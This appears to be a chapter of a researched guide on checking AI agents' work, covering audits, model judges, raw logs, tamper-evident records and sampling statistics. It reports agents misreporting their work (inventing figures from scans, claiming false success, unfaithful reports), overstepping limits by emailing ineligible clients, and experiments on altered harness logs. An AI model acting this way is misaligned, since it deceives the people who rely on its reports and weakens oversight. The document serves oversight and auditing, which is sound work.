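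At step 124 of 210, the agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, wrote that the bill showed 19 March instead of 20 March, and it clicked the button to edit the bill. At step 165, the bill appeared as paid, and the agent judged this a success and ticked the bill off its list. Its final summary gave the date as 20 March, but the database still had 19 March.

The agent looked at the bill again but checked only its status and balance, and a bill with the wrong date can still be paid in full. Checking the date would have caught the error. A one-day error in the middle of March probably does little harm, but at the end of a month it could put the expense in the wrong accounting period.

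The same agent made a more serious mistake in another task, where it had to create a company customer named Arcturus Digital. It also filled in the contact person's name, so the program created an individual customer, Elena Vasquez, and listed the company as a detail. The agent then attached two invoices, a payment and a journal entry to her. Later it opened a balance report, saw the expected $55,000 next to "Elena Vasquez (Arcturus Digital)", and took this as confirmation.

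The checking software searched for a customer called Arcturus Digital, found none, and returned a balance of zero. That balance was misleading because the $55,000 was in the accounts under another name. The agent lost 10 of the 33 available points for this single mistake because four later checks depended on the missing customer. A failed check is good evidence that something is wrong, but somebody may have to open the records to find out what.

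### Redoing the task

Another method is to have a second person do the task from the original request, without seeing the agent's result, and compare the two results. Someone else settles any disagreements. Two labellers produced the answer key for Gosmar and Zenezini's invoice system in roughly this way.

Redoing a task catches mistakes that nobody thought to write a rule for. Suppose an agent gets 50 of 1,000 invoices wrong, and a clerk who re-enters them all gets 20 wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about one invoice, so comparing the two sets exposes nearly all of the agent's errors. But if 15 of the clerk's errors come from an outdated supplier list that the agent also used, both sets will contain the same 15 wrong entries, and the comparison won't reveal them.

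Having a person redo the agent's task independently costs about as much as doing the work without an agent, so most organisations could afford it only for a sample. A second run by the same agent is cheaper but more likely to repeat the first run's mistakes. The two results can also differ without either being wrong, because two bookkeepers can reasonably choose different accounts for the same purchase.

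### Expert review of the product

A report or presentation may have no required state to check it against, so an expert has to judge it. Experts are good at noticing weak arguments, odd figures and the wrong tone, but they can't tell where a plausible figure came from without going back to the source.

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with 48 hired professionals on 16 tasks. One agent had to copy figures from scanned bills into a spreadsheet. It could not extract the data, so it entered plausible made-up amounts without saying so. An accountant who reviewed only the spreadsheet could easily have approved it, but comparing one line with its bill might have shown that the amounts were made up.

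In another task, an agent had trouble extracting figures from company reports the user had supplied, and switched to reports it found on the web. Even if the substitute figures were right, a reviewer would have needed to know that they came from other files. Both cases involve agents from 2025, and newer models read scanned documents much better. But the weakness in the review remains, because it doesn't depend on why the figure was wrong.

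Expert review can also fail when each item is acceptable on its own but the set as a whole is wrong. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, Voroshilov (2026) simulated a small Hong Kong asset manager whose agent emailed quarterly results to clients. Of the 415 contacts, 14 were eligible to receive them. When the agent's instructions left out the eligibility rules and a manager kept pressing for more recipients, the agent contacted ineligible people in 13 of 15 runs. In one run, it contacted 220 people.

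Each email was correct and well written, so a compliance officer who read them one at a time would have had no reason to object. The review failed because it checked emails individually, while the rule applied to the mailing list. Anyone who compared the list of recipients with the firm's consent records would have found the breach, so Voroshilov goes too far in concluding that it is visible only in the sequence of searches the agent made.

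### Models as judges

A language model acting as judge is cheap enough to use on every run. However, it misses anything left out of the evidence it is given, and it can misjudge evidence that is complete.

In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks*, Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel (2026) compared agents' own success reports with manual checks, in a controlled experiment rather than in office work. The agents had to install programs that search for faults in software and run them on real projects, in 35 combinations of program and project. The researchers built a working example of each combination themselves. A person then reran the agent's setup and compared its output with the example.

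| Agent and model | Self-validated success | Verified by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-SWE-Agent, GPT-5-nano | 100% | 9% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 57% |
| ExecutionAgent, Gemini-3-Flash | 86% | 77% |
| AnalysisAgent, Gemini-3-Flash | 97% | 94% |

Agents often stopped too early, for example after displaying the program's help page or trying it on a toy file. The largest gaps between the self-validated and verified rates are far too big to be due to chance. Small gaps are weak evidence, because the self-validated rates are averages over three runs and the hand checks cover only one. For ExecutionAgent with GPT-5-nano, the verified rate (40%) was higher than the self-validated rate (30%). One person did most of the checking, without a second person to measure agreement.

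AnalysisAgent, which the researchers designed, includes a model judge. When the agent claims to be done, the same model receives a package of evidence in a separate session: commands, recent output and the location of the files, but not the agent's reasoning. If the judge rejects the claim, the agent continues. Bouzenia and colleagues tested this design with DeepSeek-V3.2, once with each kind of judge. Converted from percentages to counts, the results were:

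| Judge | Tasks reported as done | Verified by hand |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 34 of 35 | 31 |
| A different model, Gemini-3-Flash | 31 of 35 | 28 |
| None | 27 of 35 | 24 |

Each version ended with three false claims of success. The judge therefore helped the agent finish more tasks, presumably because the agent resumed work after a rejection, but it hardly made the claims more reliable. With the same-model judge, 91% of claims were correct, compared with 89% without a judge. Bouzenia and colleagues infer that giving the judge separate evidence matters more than using a different model. They may be right, but a difference of three tasks in single runs could easily be due to chance.

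A judge can also err mostly in one direction. For ThinkingBox, Li and colleagues had two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, review 19,390 messages from the simulated users, flag any that contained unsupported facts, and debate the cases where they disagreed. Two people then reviewed 60 flagged messages and 60 that had passed. Both agreed with the models on all 60 passes, but one confirmed only 32 of the flags and the other only 30. The raw flag rate would have been far too high an estimate of how often the simulated users invented things, so a judge's rate needs correcting against a hand-checked sample.

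### Success in real conversations

The Economic Index, Anthropic's continuing analysis of how people use Claude, applies a model judge to field data. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) introduced new measures of use, including whether Claude succeeded at the task. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that the data consisted of one million conversations on Claude.ai and one million transcripts from Anthropic's programming interface, which mostly serves businesses. All the data date from November 2025.

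Anthropic produces the measures by asking Claude specific questions about anonymised transcripts, so Claude is judging Claude's work, mostly from the same text that records it. The criterion is at least the same for every conversation. Anthropic has an obvious stake in the results, but it roughly halved its forecast of productivity gains after taking failures into account.

Researchers could validate such a rating in two ways. They could have people read the same transcripts and see whether they agree with Claude. That would test how well Claude reads transcripts, but people would also miss errors that surface only after the conversation ends. If a user copies a formula into a spreadsheet and discovers a week later that it is wrong, the conversation still looks like a success. Researchers could also compare the rating with what happened to the work, but this requires records from outside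 the conversation, which are hard to match with anonymised transcripts. Without that comparison, the rating is best read as "the conversation appeared to succeed".

Comparisons between groups are somewhat more reliable than the overall rate, as long as the judge is equally lenient with each group. The January analysis found that success falls as work becomes more complex. If Claude overlooks more mistakes in complex work, which seems likely, the true decline is steeper than the measured one. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) found that experienced users were more likely to get successful responses. They may well be better at using Claude, but they may also write clearer requests or end conversations more neatly, and either could affect the judge's rating.

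### What organisations do

Of the 20 deployment teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 15 had no formal benchmark and relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which different users receive different versions of the agent. An A/B test can show which version users prefer, but both versions could process the same invoice incorrectly.

Of the five teams with a test set, one had experts label the answers from scratch, and the other four built theirs from existing material such as logs and support tickets. Teams in several fields started with a small set of questions and approved answers, then added expert-reviewed cases from real use. An accounts department could sensibly start the same way and turn each wrong entry it finds into a test for the next version of the agent.

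Once an agent is in use, people often make the final decision. At one company, for example, the agent recommends a repair and an engineer carries it out. The engineer therefore has a reason to look at the actual system before acting, while an office reviewer who can approve with one click does not.

Every interviewed team that used a model judge combined it with human review. The judge scores its confidence in each response, and experts review the responses with low scores plus a random share of those with high scores. Without the random share, experts would miss bad responses that received high scores, and the team could not tell whether its judge was too lenient.

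Pan and colleagues collected these accounts between April and November 2025, partly through their own professional networks, from teams whose agents had reached real users. The accounts cover how the teams check their agents' work, but not how many errors those checks catch. Pan and colleagues describe direct audits of deployed systems as work still in progress.

### When the check is wrong

Software that checks agents can contain mistakes like any other software, and some of them make the agent look better. While piloting the simulated asset manager, Voroshilov discovered four faults in the test environment, none of which produced an error message:

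| Fault | Effect on the test |
|---|---|
| The contact search returned nothing when it could not interpret a query | The agent learned that nobody matched |
| The search ignored misspelled field names | The agent received the whole database and treated it as a filtered list |
| Every portfolio had the same plausible figures | The agent could not notice that it had looked up the wrong one |
| A broad search returned the 50 contacts with the best paperwork | The agent could not reach ineligible people, even if it tried |

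The last fault made the agent appear to obey the rules. Voroshilov found it by looking for ways the environment might be protecting the agent, not through a failing test. The faults invalidated six pilot runs, and Voroshilov discarded another 45.

The analysis had errors too. A summary table left out one of the rules, so a breach that occurred in 17 of 20 runs appeared as zeros. An early count also recorded emails as sent when a safeguard had blocked them, which reversed the result of one experiment.

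Voroshilov corrected these, but the published paper still contains at least two errors. The abstract gives the share of recipients without demonstrable consent as 94%, but the paper's count for the largest run is 131 of 220, or 60%. The 94% matches the share who were ineligible for any reason. The abstract also compares breaches in 13 of 15 runs with breaches in two of 15 when the instructions included the rules. The second figure comes from a version with three messages from the manager instead of six, and the comparable figure is four. The main finding still holds after both corrections.

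Voroshilov advises on AI governance and designed the safeguards that the study recommends, so the study does not meet the condition that researchers have no stake in the result. The paper discloses this, and the code and logs are public, so others can repeat the analysis.

An organisation can test its check before relying on it by planting errors, as Khattab and colleagues did with false amounts. An accounts department could take a copy of its ledger, swap the two Harrows on one entry, duplicate another and move a third into the wrong month. If the check misses any of these errors, it will miss them in real work too. The copy should also include some unusual but correct entries, since staff soon ignore a check that raises too many false alarms. The check should always distinguish a search that failed from one that found nothing wrong.

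## What raw audit records can and cannot show

By the time anyone checks whether a run was correct, other staff have often edited the ledger and may have quietly corrected the agent's entry. The reviewer then has to rely on the *raw audit record*, the event-by-event log of the run before anyone has summarised or labelled it. How much this record can show depends largely on who or what wrote it.

### Four records with different writers

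| Record | Writer | Evidence about an email | Evidence about a ledger row |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's transcript | The model | The model wrote that it had sent the email | The model wrote that it had changed the row |
| The harness log | The harness | The agent requested the email, and the mail program gave a certain reply | The agent requested certain values, and the ledger program gave a certain reply |
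| The application's own history | The mail gateway or the ledger program | The gateway delivered the message to an address at a certain time | A user account changed the row from one value to another |
| Snapshots before and after | Whoever copies the data | A new message is in the "Sent" folder | The row differs between the two copies |

Many harnesses save the first two in one file, so readers can easily mistake the model's words for evidence of an action. A harness log is also misleading if it keeps requests without their results. In *Soei*, a study of 45 real sessions with a coding agent, Khan and Kumar K S (2026) found that 40 of 3,548 requested edits (1.1%) never succeeded; a log of requests alone would show those 40 edits as made.

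The application's history is usually the best evidence of a single change. But if the agent works through an employee's account, the history doesn't show which of them made the change. Snapshots catch changes that nobody expected, but they don't show who made them, and they miss anything changed and then changed back between snapshots.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, combines several of these records in an invented case. A firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. Zhao narrows this to something that an auditor can check: in March, every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm was covered by a permission that a signed-in person had approved beforehand. The agent keeps a log, an authorisation server records the permissions, and a mail gateway records the deliveries. Three of the emails turn out differently:

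- For the first, the server recorded an approval for that recipient and that file, and the gateway delivered the same file four seconds later. This email followed the rule.
- For the second, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, but the server has no matching permission. If the server's log is complete, this email broke the rule.
- For the third, the server's log for that hour was lost when the firm moved its storage. Nobody can tell whether a permission existed.

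The second email is enough to refute the firm's claim about March. To support the claim, an auditor would need evidence that the records cover every email and that each email followed the rule. Digital signatures can show that nobody has changed the entries in a log, but not that every email has an entry. To find missing entries, the auditor needs a second record that the agent doesn't write, such as the log of a gateway that all external mail must pass through. Even a complete set of records would not show whether the employee understood what they were approving.

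### What other people can do with raw records

Readers who have the raw events can recount the results using a different unit or definition of success from the one in the published summary. Nguyen and Tran released summaries of their 1,801 verification rows but not the raw events, so outsiders can't do this.

*Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (Ren and Ahn, 2026) uses the full logs of SharpInsight, a business-analysis agent that the researchers' own team operates. Ren and Ahn first removed the 16.1% of turns (a turn is one request and its answer) that came from a test account or from clicks on suggested questions. The long reports for the suggested questions were already stored and failed to arrive only 0.2% of the time, compared with 7.9% for real requests, so including them would have made the agent look more reliable than it was.

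Ren and Ahn then counted the same failures by turn, by session and by user. Delivery failed in 3.6% of 8,537 turns, and these failures affected 5.6% of 4,393 sessions and 10.3% of 1,136 users. The share of users affected cannot be worked out from the per-turn rate alone.

A stricter definition of success can change a result even more. Khan and Kumar K S studied an agent that marked 322 to-do items as completed after making edits. For 186 of them (57.8%), the log contained no check of any kind between the edit and the agent marking the item as completed.

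The researchers also had to correct their own rules for recognising a check. Under the first version, 42.1% of code-changing exchanges appeared to end without a check, partly because the rules missed informal checks such as loading the changed code. The researchers could revise the rules and recount only because they still had the logs, and after three revisions the figure was 25.1%.

Raw records also let people check an agent's account of its own work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real conversations with developers against the records of the work that preceded them. In 162 of the reports (37%), at least one claim contradicted the record or went beyond what it supported. An unsupported claim may still be true, so the share of reports containing a false claim could be lower than 37%.

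Other agent reports in the same study were plainly false. One agent created four to-do files and reported that the total had risen from 6 to 14, although the directory listing showed 10. Another reported that its fix was running and healthy, but it relied on a health check of the previous version. An accounts agent could make the same mistake by citing last month's reconciliation as evidence for this month's entries.

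Tracing a fault usually requires the order and timing of events, which summaries tend to omit. In SharpInsight's normal mode, 38.7% of answers that arrived within five seconds failed, while those that took ten seconds to two minutes almost never did. This gives an engineer a lead to investigate, although Ren and Ahn warn that such patterns may accompany failures without causing them.

A recount can introduce new errors. One of Ren and Ahn's rules searched the Chinese-language conversations for the word "human". In 87% of its matches, the rule had instead found the first part of the word for "artificial intelligence". Going back to the text revealed the mistake, which a count of matches alone would not have shown.

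### The Praxa audit

Some of the most misleading figures are arithmetically correct. *When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things* (Creadore and Woakz, 2026) traces several figures about the Praxa agent system back to the records and code that produced them. Creadore has an address at Praxa, so this was not an outside audit.

One report covered 139 test cases for the part of the software that decides which tools to offer the agent. No model ran in these tests. The software passed 112 cases (80.6%) and failed 27, but the report listed zero "gating failures", which are failures that block the release of a new version. The developers had exempted all 27 as known gaps.

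That can be a sensible policy, since otherwise one old fault would hold up every release. The zero is correct for the gate, but a manager could easily mistake it for a perfect test score. All 63 cases in the "legacy" category passed, but only 64.5% of the other 76 did.

The other problem was in a field that appeared to record how long tool calls took. It had values for 8,395 calls, with a median of 1.8 seconds. The 99th percentile, the value that 99% of the calls should not exceed, depended heavily on which calls were included:

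| Calls included | Number | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| All with a recorded duration | 8,395 | 24.9 days |
| All except those at the largest storable value | 8,274 | 5.2 days |
| Completed calls observed by the server | 7,068 | 38 seconds |

The field can't hold a number above 2,147,483,647, or 24.9 days in milliseconds. Of the 8,395 calls, 121 had that value. One per cent of the calls is about 84, so the 99th percentile equals the field's maximum.

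It is very unlikely that any tool ran for 25 days. The user's app had never reported a result for any of the 121 calls. According to the labels and the database code, a clean-up program later marked such calls as failed and stored the time since each had started, capped at the largest number the field could hold. The field therefore contained both the running times of tools and the ages of abandoned calls.

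Deleting the 121 values doesn't solve the problem, because another 177 abandoned calls had ages below the limit. The 38-second figure avoids both groups by including only completed calls that the server itself observed. It is reasonable for those calls, but it leaves out every failed call, so it does not describe how long users waited in general.

Another 437 completed calls in the server group have no recorded duration. Of the calls with a recorded duration, 98.6% took no more than 30 seconds. The true share for all completed calls would be 92.8% if all 437 took longer than that, and 98.7% if none did. Creadore and Woakz report both limits instead of guessing the missing values. An organisation could do the same for invoices with no recorded outcome.

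### Matching the log with the changes

Someone who has both a log and snapshots can test whether they match. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, defines such a test for agents whose irreversible actions need approval. Let *D* be the list of changes found by comparing the data before and after a run. Let *S* be the list of changes that the log records as approved and carried out. Each item is reduced to an operation and its target, such as "delete, contract.docx". The run passes if

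*D* = *S*

with repeated items counted separately. Every change must have a log entry, and every logged change must exist.

A change with no log entry suggests that the agent bypassed the approval step. If the log has an entry for a change that never happened, either the log is false or the action failed without an error. Both mismatches appear if the agent had approval to delete one file but deleted another.

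Metere ran the test on 27,000 simulated runs, four fifths of which contained a planted fault. The test caught every fault and raised no false alarms. But it catches these kinds of fault by definition, so the result mainly shows that the program makes the comparison correctly.

Here is how the test would treat four mistakes by an invoice agent:

| Mistake | Logged entries | New ledger entries | Result |
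|---|---|---|---|
| It entered the invoice twice after a dropped connection and logged one entry | 1 | 2 | Fail |
| It logged an entry that the ledger program had rejected | 1 | 0 | Fail |
| It entered the invoice under the wrong Harrow | 1 | 1 | Pass |
| It overlooked the invoice | 0 | 0 | Pass |

The last two runs pass although both are wrong. Metere acknowledges that the test does not check content, so an approved change to the right file passes even if the agent writes the wrong text. Comparing the content as well would not catch the wrong Harrow, because the log and the ledger contain the same wrong account number. Finding that mistake requires checking the invoice, as in any end-state check.

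The test also misses an agent that reads confidential data and passes it on without changing anything. In a shared ledger, the test works only if the history records who made each change. But it doesn't require knowing the right answer, so an organisation can apply it to every run and reserve the more laborious comparison with invoices for a sample.

### What the logs leave out

Most monitoring of live agents relies on execution records, which list the steps that ran, how long they took and whether they returned an error. To find out how much these records miss, Ren and Ahn had a language model examine 107 SharpInsight sessions for the quality of the answers, the course of the conversation and whether the agent followed its instructions. Fixed rules then turned the model's findings into flags. The full evaluation flagged 55 sessions. Monitoring the execution records alone would have flagged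 only six of these and missed the other 49.

Most of the difference came from how the conversation went. In 27 sessions this was the only reason for a flag, for example because the user had to repeat a request or gave up. The logs contained this evidence too, but in the users' messages, where a program looking for errors would not find it.

The 55 does not measure the failure rate, because Ren and Ahn deliberately included a large share of difficult sessions, no person checked the model's judgements against known answers, and a repeated request does not prove that the first answer was wrong. Weak rules may also explain part of the gap, since the execution rules found only a third of the execution failures that closer examination identified. A dashboard that showed six problem sessions would still have given this team a false picture.

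Shortening the records also made reports look more consistent. To save money, Ren and Ahn at first gave the model only the beginning and end of long answers, typically about 6% of the text for the longest reports. Based on these excerpts, 18 of 20 reports appeared free of contradictions. When the model read the same reports in full, only one did.

Entries can also be missing from the harness log itself. In a controlled experiment, *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran coding agents in five harnesses and kept a separate log outside each one. Of 365 unaltered records, 33 would have misled a reader. Nearly all of the 33 came from one harness, SWE-agent. When the model requests several tool calls in a single reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks again, but omits both the reply and the rejection from its saved record. In one set of 28 runs, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were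 missing for this or a similar reason.

The harness had rejected the missing calls, so the gaps concern what the model attempted, not what it changed. They would still mislead an engineer trying to find out why a run took so long. The 9% rate of missing calls is specific to SWE-agent, since the other four harnesses had very few. The more general problem is that incomplete records can look orderly, and the researchers noticed these gaps only because they had a second log.

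Audit logs also often omit work done by people. If a clerk phones Harrow Paper Ltd to confirm an amount, the harness log does not record the call. Khan and Kumar K S note this limit in their own result, since the developer may have tested some of the 186 unchecked items by hand. The log can show that the agent left no evidence of a check, but not that nobody checked.

Some questions can't be answered from the records. In another part of their study, Yang and colleagues examined 395 claims from cases in which an agent had admitted or corrected a mistake after a user challenged it. For 56 of these claims, the records didn't show the state of the work clearly enough to determine exactly what had been wrong with the claim.

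### Why organisations seldom publish their logs

A log detailed enough to be useful usually contains information an organisation can't publish. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a complete log may include the whole task, the model's reasoning and personal data, which makes it an attractive target for thieves. In an accounts department, the log would include suppliers' bank details and perhaps employees' expense claims.

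Khan and Kumar K S found text that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 log records from 16 of their 45 sessions. Many of these matches may have been harmless or repeated, since the most reliable ones came from only five distinct keys. But five working keys could cause serious trouble, and they did not release the logs.

They also built a reduced log that stores no content. It records that an edit happened, whether it succeeded and whether a check followed, and it replaces file names with codes. It took up a fifth of the space and contained none of the suspicious text. An outsider could use such a log to recount completed items under a stricter definition, but not to find the wrong Harrow, because the supplier's name is part of the omitted content.

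As a different compromise, Creadore and Woakz released a table of how often each exact duration occurred in each group of calls, without conversations or user identifiers. Readers can recalculate the percentiles from it but cannot connect a call to a task or work out how many tasks succeeded. Creadore and Woakz add that removing identifiers does not guarantee anonymity.

An organisation that can't publish its logs could let an auditor examine them on its premises. Readers would have to trust the auditor, but the auditor could count the runs again and look up the invoices.

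### A separate keeper

An agent that can write to its own log can also alter it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep a simple log file without the protection that operating systems give their logs. Dai and colleagues used a language model to audit 16 agent frameworks, and the audit found none whose records an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote them.

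Sealing the log is a partial remedy. A harness can give each entry a mathematical fingerprint that depends on all the earlier entries, which makes later changes detectable. The seal cannot reveal that an entry was false from the start. When Dai and colleagues made a harness write false records in 28 runs, the seal passed verification every time.

Careful reading does not reliably detect altered records either. The researchers changed one item in each of 115 records and asked people and models whether the records had been altered. By majority vote, the people identified 37% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 10% of the originals. One of the better models identified 49% and wrongly suspected 5%.

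Comparing the harness's record with the separate log worked much better. Using rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records as altered. These were short programming tasks in a controlled setting, so the exact rates may not hold in offices, but the method needs only two records of the same events from different sources.

The separate log has to cover actions as well as messages. In one test, the harness gave the model a false result and wrote the same result in its own record. The false result also appeared in a log of the model's messages, but a log of the programs that had run showed it was false in all 11 cases where there was a real failure to hide.

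Rules are slowly moving in this direction. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has called for logs that agent systems can't tamper with. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks developers to record tool calls and their outcomes, and asks organisations that deploy agents to protect the logs. The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to support automatic logging, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. Zhao notes that the Act does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

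Something other than the agent and its harness should therefore keep the record. Offices already have some of these records, because mail gateways and ledger programs usually keep their own logs. An organisation can copy these logs to storage that the agent's account can't change, and give the agent its own account so that its actions are identifiable. If an outside supplier runs the agent, the customer should keep the copies, since the supplier has an interest in what they show.

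## Estimating the true success rate from an audited sample

Even an organisation with good records and an independent check lacks the resources to check every run. It can check a sample and estimate the success rate of the rest, provided it draws the sample at random and reports how uncertain the estimate is.

### What the status alone allows

Suppose an accounts department gives its agent 1,000 invoices, one run each. The harness marks 970 runs as successful and 30 as failed, and nobody checks the results. Even if all 30 reported failures are real, the share of correct runs could be anything from 0 to 97%. If some of the reported failures are actually correct, the upper limit rises towards 100%.

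More unchecked runs would not narrow this range.

### The stratified estimate

The department can narrow the range by checking some runs from each group:

correct share = (share marked successful × claim precision) + (share marked failed × fraction of those that are correct)

This is called a stratified estimate, because it treats the two groups, or *strata*, separately and then combines them by size. In the example:

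1. An auditor draws 100 of the 970 reported successes at random and compares each with its invoice. Twelve are wrong, so the estimated claim precision is 88%.
2. The auditor checks all 30 reported failures and finds that three are correct, or 10%.
3. The first group contributes 0.97 × 0.88 = 0.8536 and the second 0.03 × 0.10 = 0.003. The estimate is 0.8566, or 85.7%.

The checked runs need to be weighted because the auditor checked every failure but only about a tenth of the successes. Pooling them without weights would give a biased estimate of 70% (91 correct out of 130).

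The uncertainty comes entirely from the first group, since the auditor checked all of the second:

1. The variance of the estimated precision is 0.88 × 0.12 / 99 = 0.00107.
2. The auditor has already seen 100 of the 970 runs, which reduces the variance by the factor 1 − 100/970, to 0.00096.
3. The square root is 0.031. Multiplying by the group's weight, 0.97, gives a standard error of 0.030.
4. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or 5.9 percentage points.

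The estimated success rate is 85.7%, with an interval of roughly 80% to 92%. If the department repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends the Wilson interval, a slightly different calculation, for yes/no results in samples of up to 100. Here it gives about 78% to 91%.

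A real audit of the same size produced a similar margin. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes a system that generates practice runs for agents that operate programs through the screen. Annotators judged 100 randomly drawn runs without seeing the results from the system's automatic verifier. Their judgments matched those results on 87 runs, with a 95% interval of 79.0% to 92.2%.

The narrow interval relies on the audited runs having been chosen at random. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this interval from what the checked runs prove by themselves. In the invoice example, the auditor knows that 91 runs are correct and 39 are wrong, which leaves 870 unknown. The true success rate could therefore be anywhere from 9.1% to 96.1%. If the auditor had picked the 100 invoices that were easiest to find, only that wide range would be certain.

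Leaving out runs that end without an answer can inflate the estimated success rate considerably. In a test of tool-using models, *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) reports that one model was correct in 95.3% of the runs that produced an answer but only 83.1% of all runs. The runs without an answer had either reached the step limit or stopped before giving one.

### How many runs to check

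Some organisations want to show that errors are rare rather than estimate their exact rate. If a share *e* of runs is wrong, the chance that *n* random checks all come back clean is (1 − *e*)^*n*. To rule out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5% when *e* is 1%:

0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

The auditor therefore needs 299 clean results. The number rises quickly as the target gets stricter:

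| Error rate to rule out | Clean checks needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

At 95% confidence, 100 checks with no errors only rule out error rates above about 3%. To support a claim that the error rate is below 1%, an auditor needs 299 checks with no errors. If the auditor finds one error among the 299, the claim fails, and continuing until the results look better would invalidate the calculation. A plan that allows one error needs 473 checks, and the auditor has to choose that plan before starting.

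Detecting a problem takes far fewer audits than estimating the failure rate precisely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates that 17 audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one failure when a quarter of the cases are failures. That many audits can help in deciding whether to look more closely, but they give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

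An auditor normally needs four times as many checks to halve the margin of error of an estimated rate. In the invoice example, however, about 300 checks would be enough to reduce the margin from six points to three, because they would cover nearly a third of the reported successes.

These calculations also assume that the runs are independent. Suppose the 100 checked invoices come from ten suppliers, and the agent gets either all or none of a supplier's invoices right. The audit then contains only ten independent observations. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* had a similar problem because it ran each question twice, so it also calculated intervals by resampling whole questions. An accounts department could resample whole suppliers.

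### Rare and costly tasks

A random sample may contain very few of the tasks that matter most. Suppose the 970 reported successes consist of 920 ordinary invoices and 50 in which the supplier's bank details changed. A random sample of 100 would include only about five of those 50.

The auditor could instead check 60 ordinary invoices and 40 bank changes. Suppose six of the ordinary invoices (10%) and 16 of the bank changes (40%) are wrong. The raw precision is 78%, but that figure gives the bank changes far too much weight. Applying each error rate to its whole group gives an estimated 92 wrong ordinary invoices and 20 wrong bank changes, 112 in all, so the reweighted precision is 88.5%.

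*SCALECUA* (2026), a paper on training agents to use desktop programs, reports an audit in which experts checked ten runs from each application. This gave rare and common kinds of work equal weight, as in Gosmar and Zenezini's invoice sample. The experts agreed with the automatic checks on 82.5% of the 160 runs.

Oversampling a small group usually widens the margin of error on the overall rate. In the example, the margin on precision is about seven points, compared with six for a simple random sample. Choi and colleagues saw a larger effect when they grouped a model's test answers by its stated confidence and simulated audits of 200 answers. Sampling equal numbers from each group gave a typical error of 4.56 points, compared with 2.46 for sampling in proportion to group size.

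So the reason to oversample bank changes is to learn about bank changes. That is worthwhile because an average success rate treats all errors alike. If a wrong ordinary invoice costs £15 to correct and a wrong bank change costs £1,500, the expected losses are:

| | Runs | Estimated wrong | Cost of each error | Expected loss | Loss if all were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary invoices | 920 | 92 | £15 | £1,380 | £13,800 |
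| Bank changes | 50 | 20 | £1,500 | £30,000 | £75,000 |
| Total | 970 | 112 | | £31,380 | £88,800 |

A loss-weighted success rate counts each run in proportion to what an error would cost:

loss-weighted rate = 1 − expected loss / loss if every run were wrong

The weighted success rate is 1 − 31,380 / 88,800, or about 65%, compared with an unweighted rate of 88.5%. Halving the agent's errors on ordinary invoices would raise the unweighted rate to 93% but reduce the expected loss by only 2%. Halving its errors on bank changes would raise the unweighted rate by one point and reduce the expected loss by almost half.

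The aim of the audit also determines how to divide the checks. The standard rule is to check more cases in groups that are larger or whose results vary more. *Efficient Estimation and Evaluation of Prediction Rules in Semi-Supervised Settings* (2020) derives this rule for a more general setting. For estimating the unweighted rate, the rule would assign about eight of the 100 checks to bank changes. For estimating the expected loss, the rule also takes into account the cost of an error, which makes it worth checking all 50 bank changes.

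The rule needs a guess at each group's variability before the audit. In image-classification tests, *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) found that the rule sometimes did worse than simple random sampling when these guesses were inaccurate.

### Correcting a model judge

A language model can judge all 1,000 runs cheaply, but the share it passes is not the success rate. Its *sensitivity* is the share of correct runs that it passes, and its *specificity* is the share of wrong runs that it fails. Its passes come from both kinds of run:

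pass rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge passes 80% of the runs, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%. The true success rate is then (0.80 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40), or about 73%. At that rate, about 727 of 1,000 runs are correct and 273 are wrong. The judge passes about 691 of the correct runs and 109 of the wrong ones, for a total of 800, which matches the 80% pass rate.

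The direction of the bias depends on the true rate, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. This judge overstates any true rate below 89% and understates any above it.

Judges with low specificity are common. In *VeriCUA* (2026), a judge that could read images passed 27.9% of the wrong runs and only 75% of the correct ones on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop programs. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report that two older judges passed at least 45% and 22% of wrong runs, while their own passed 1% to 8%.

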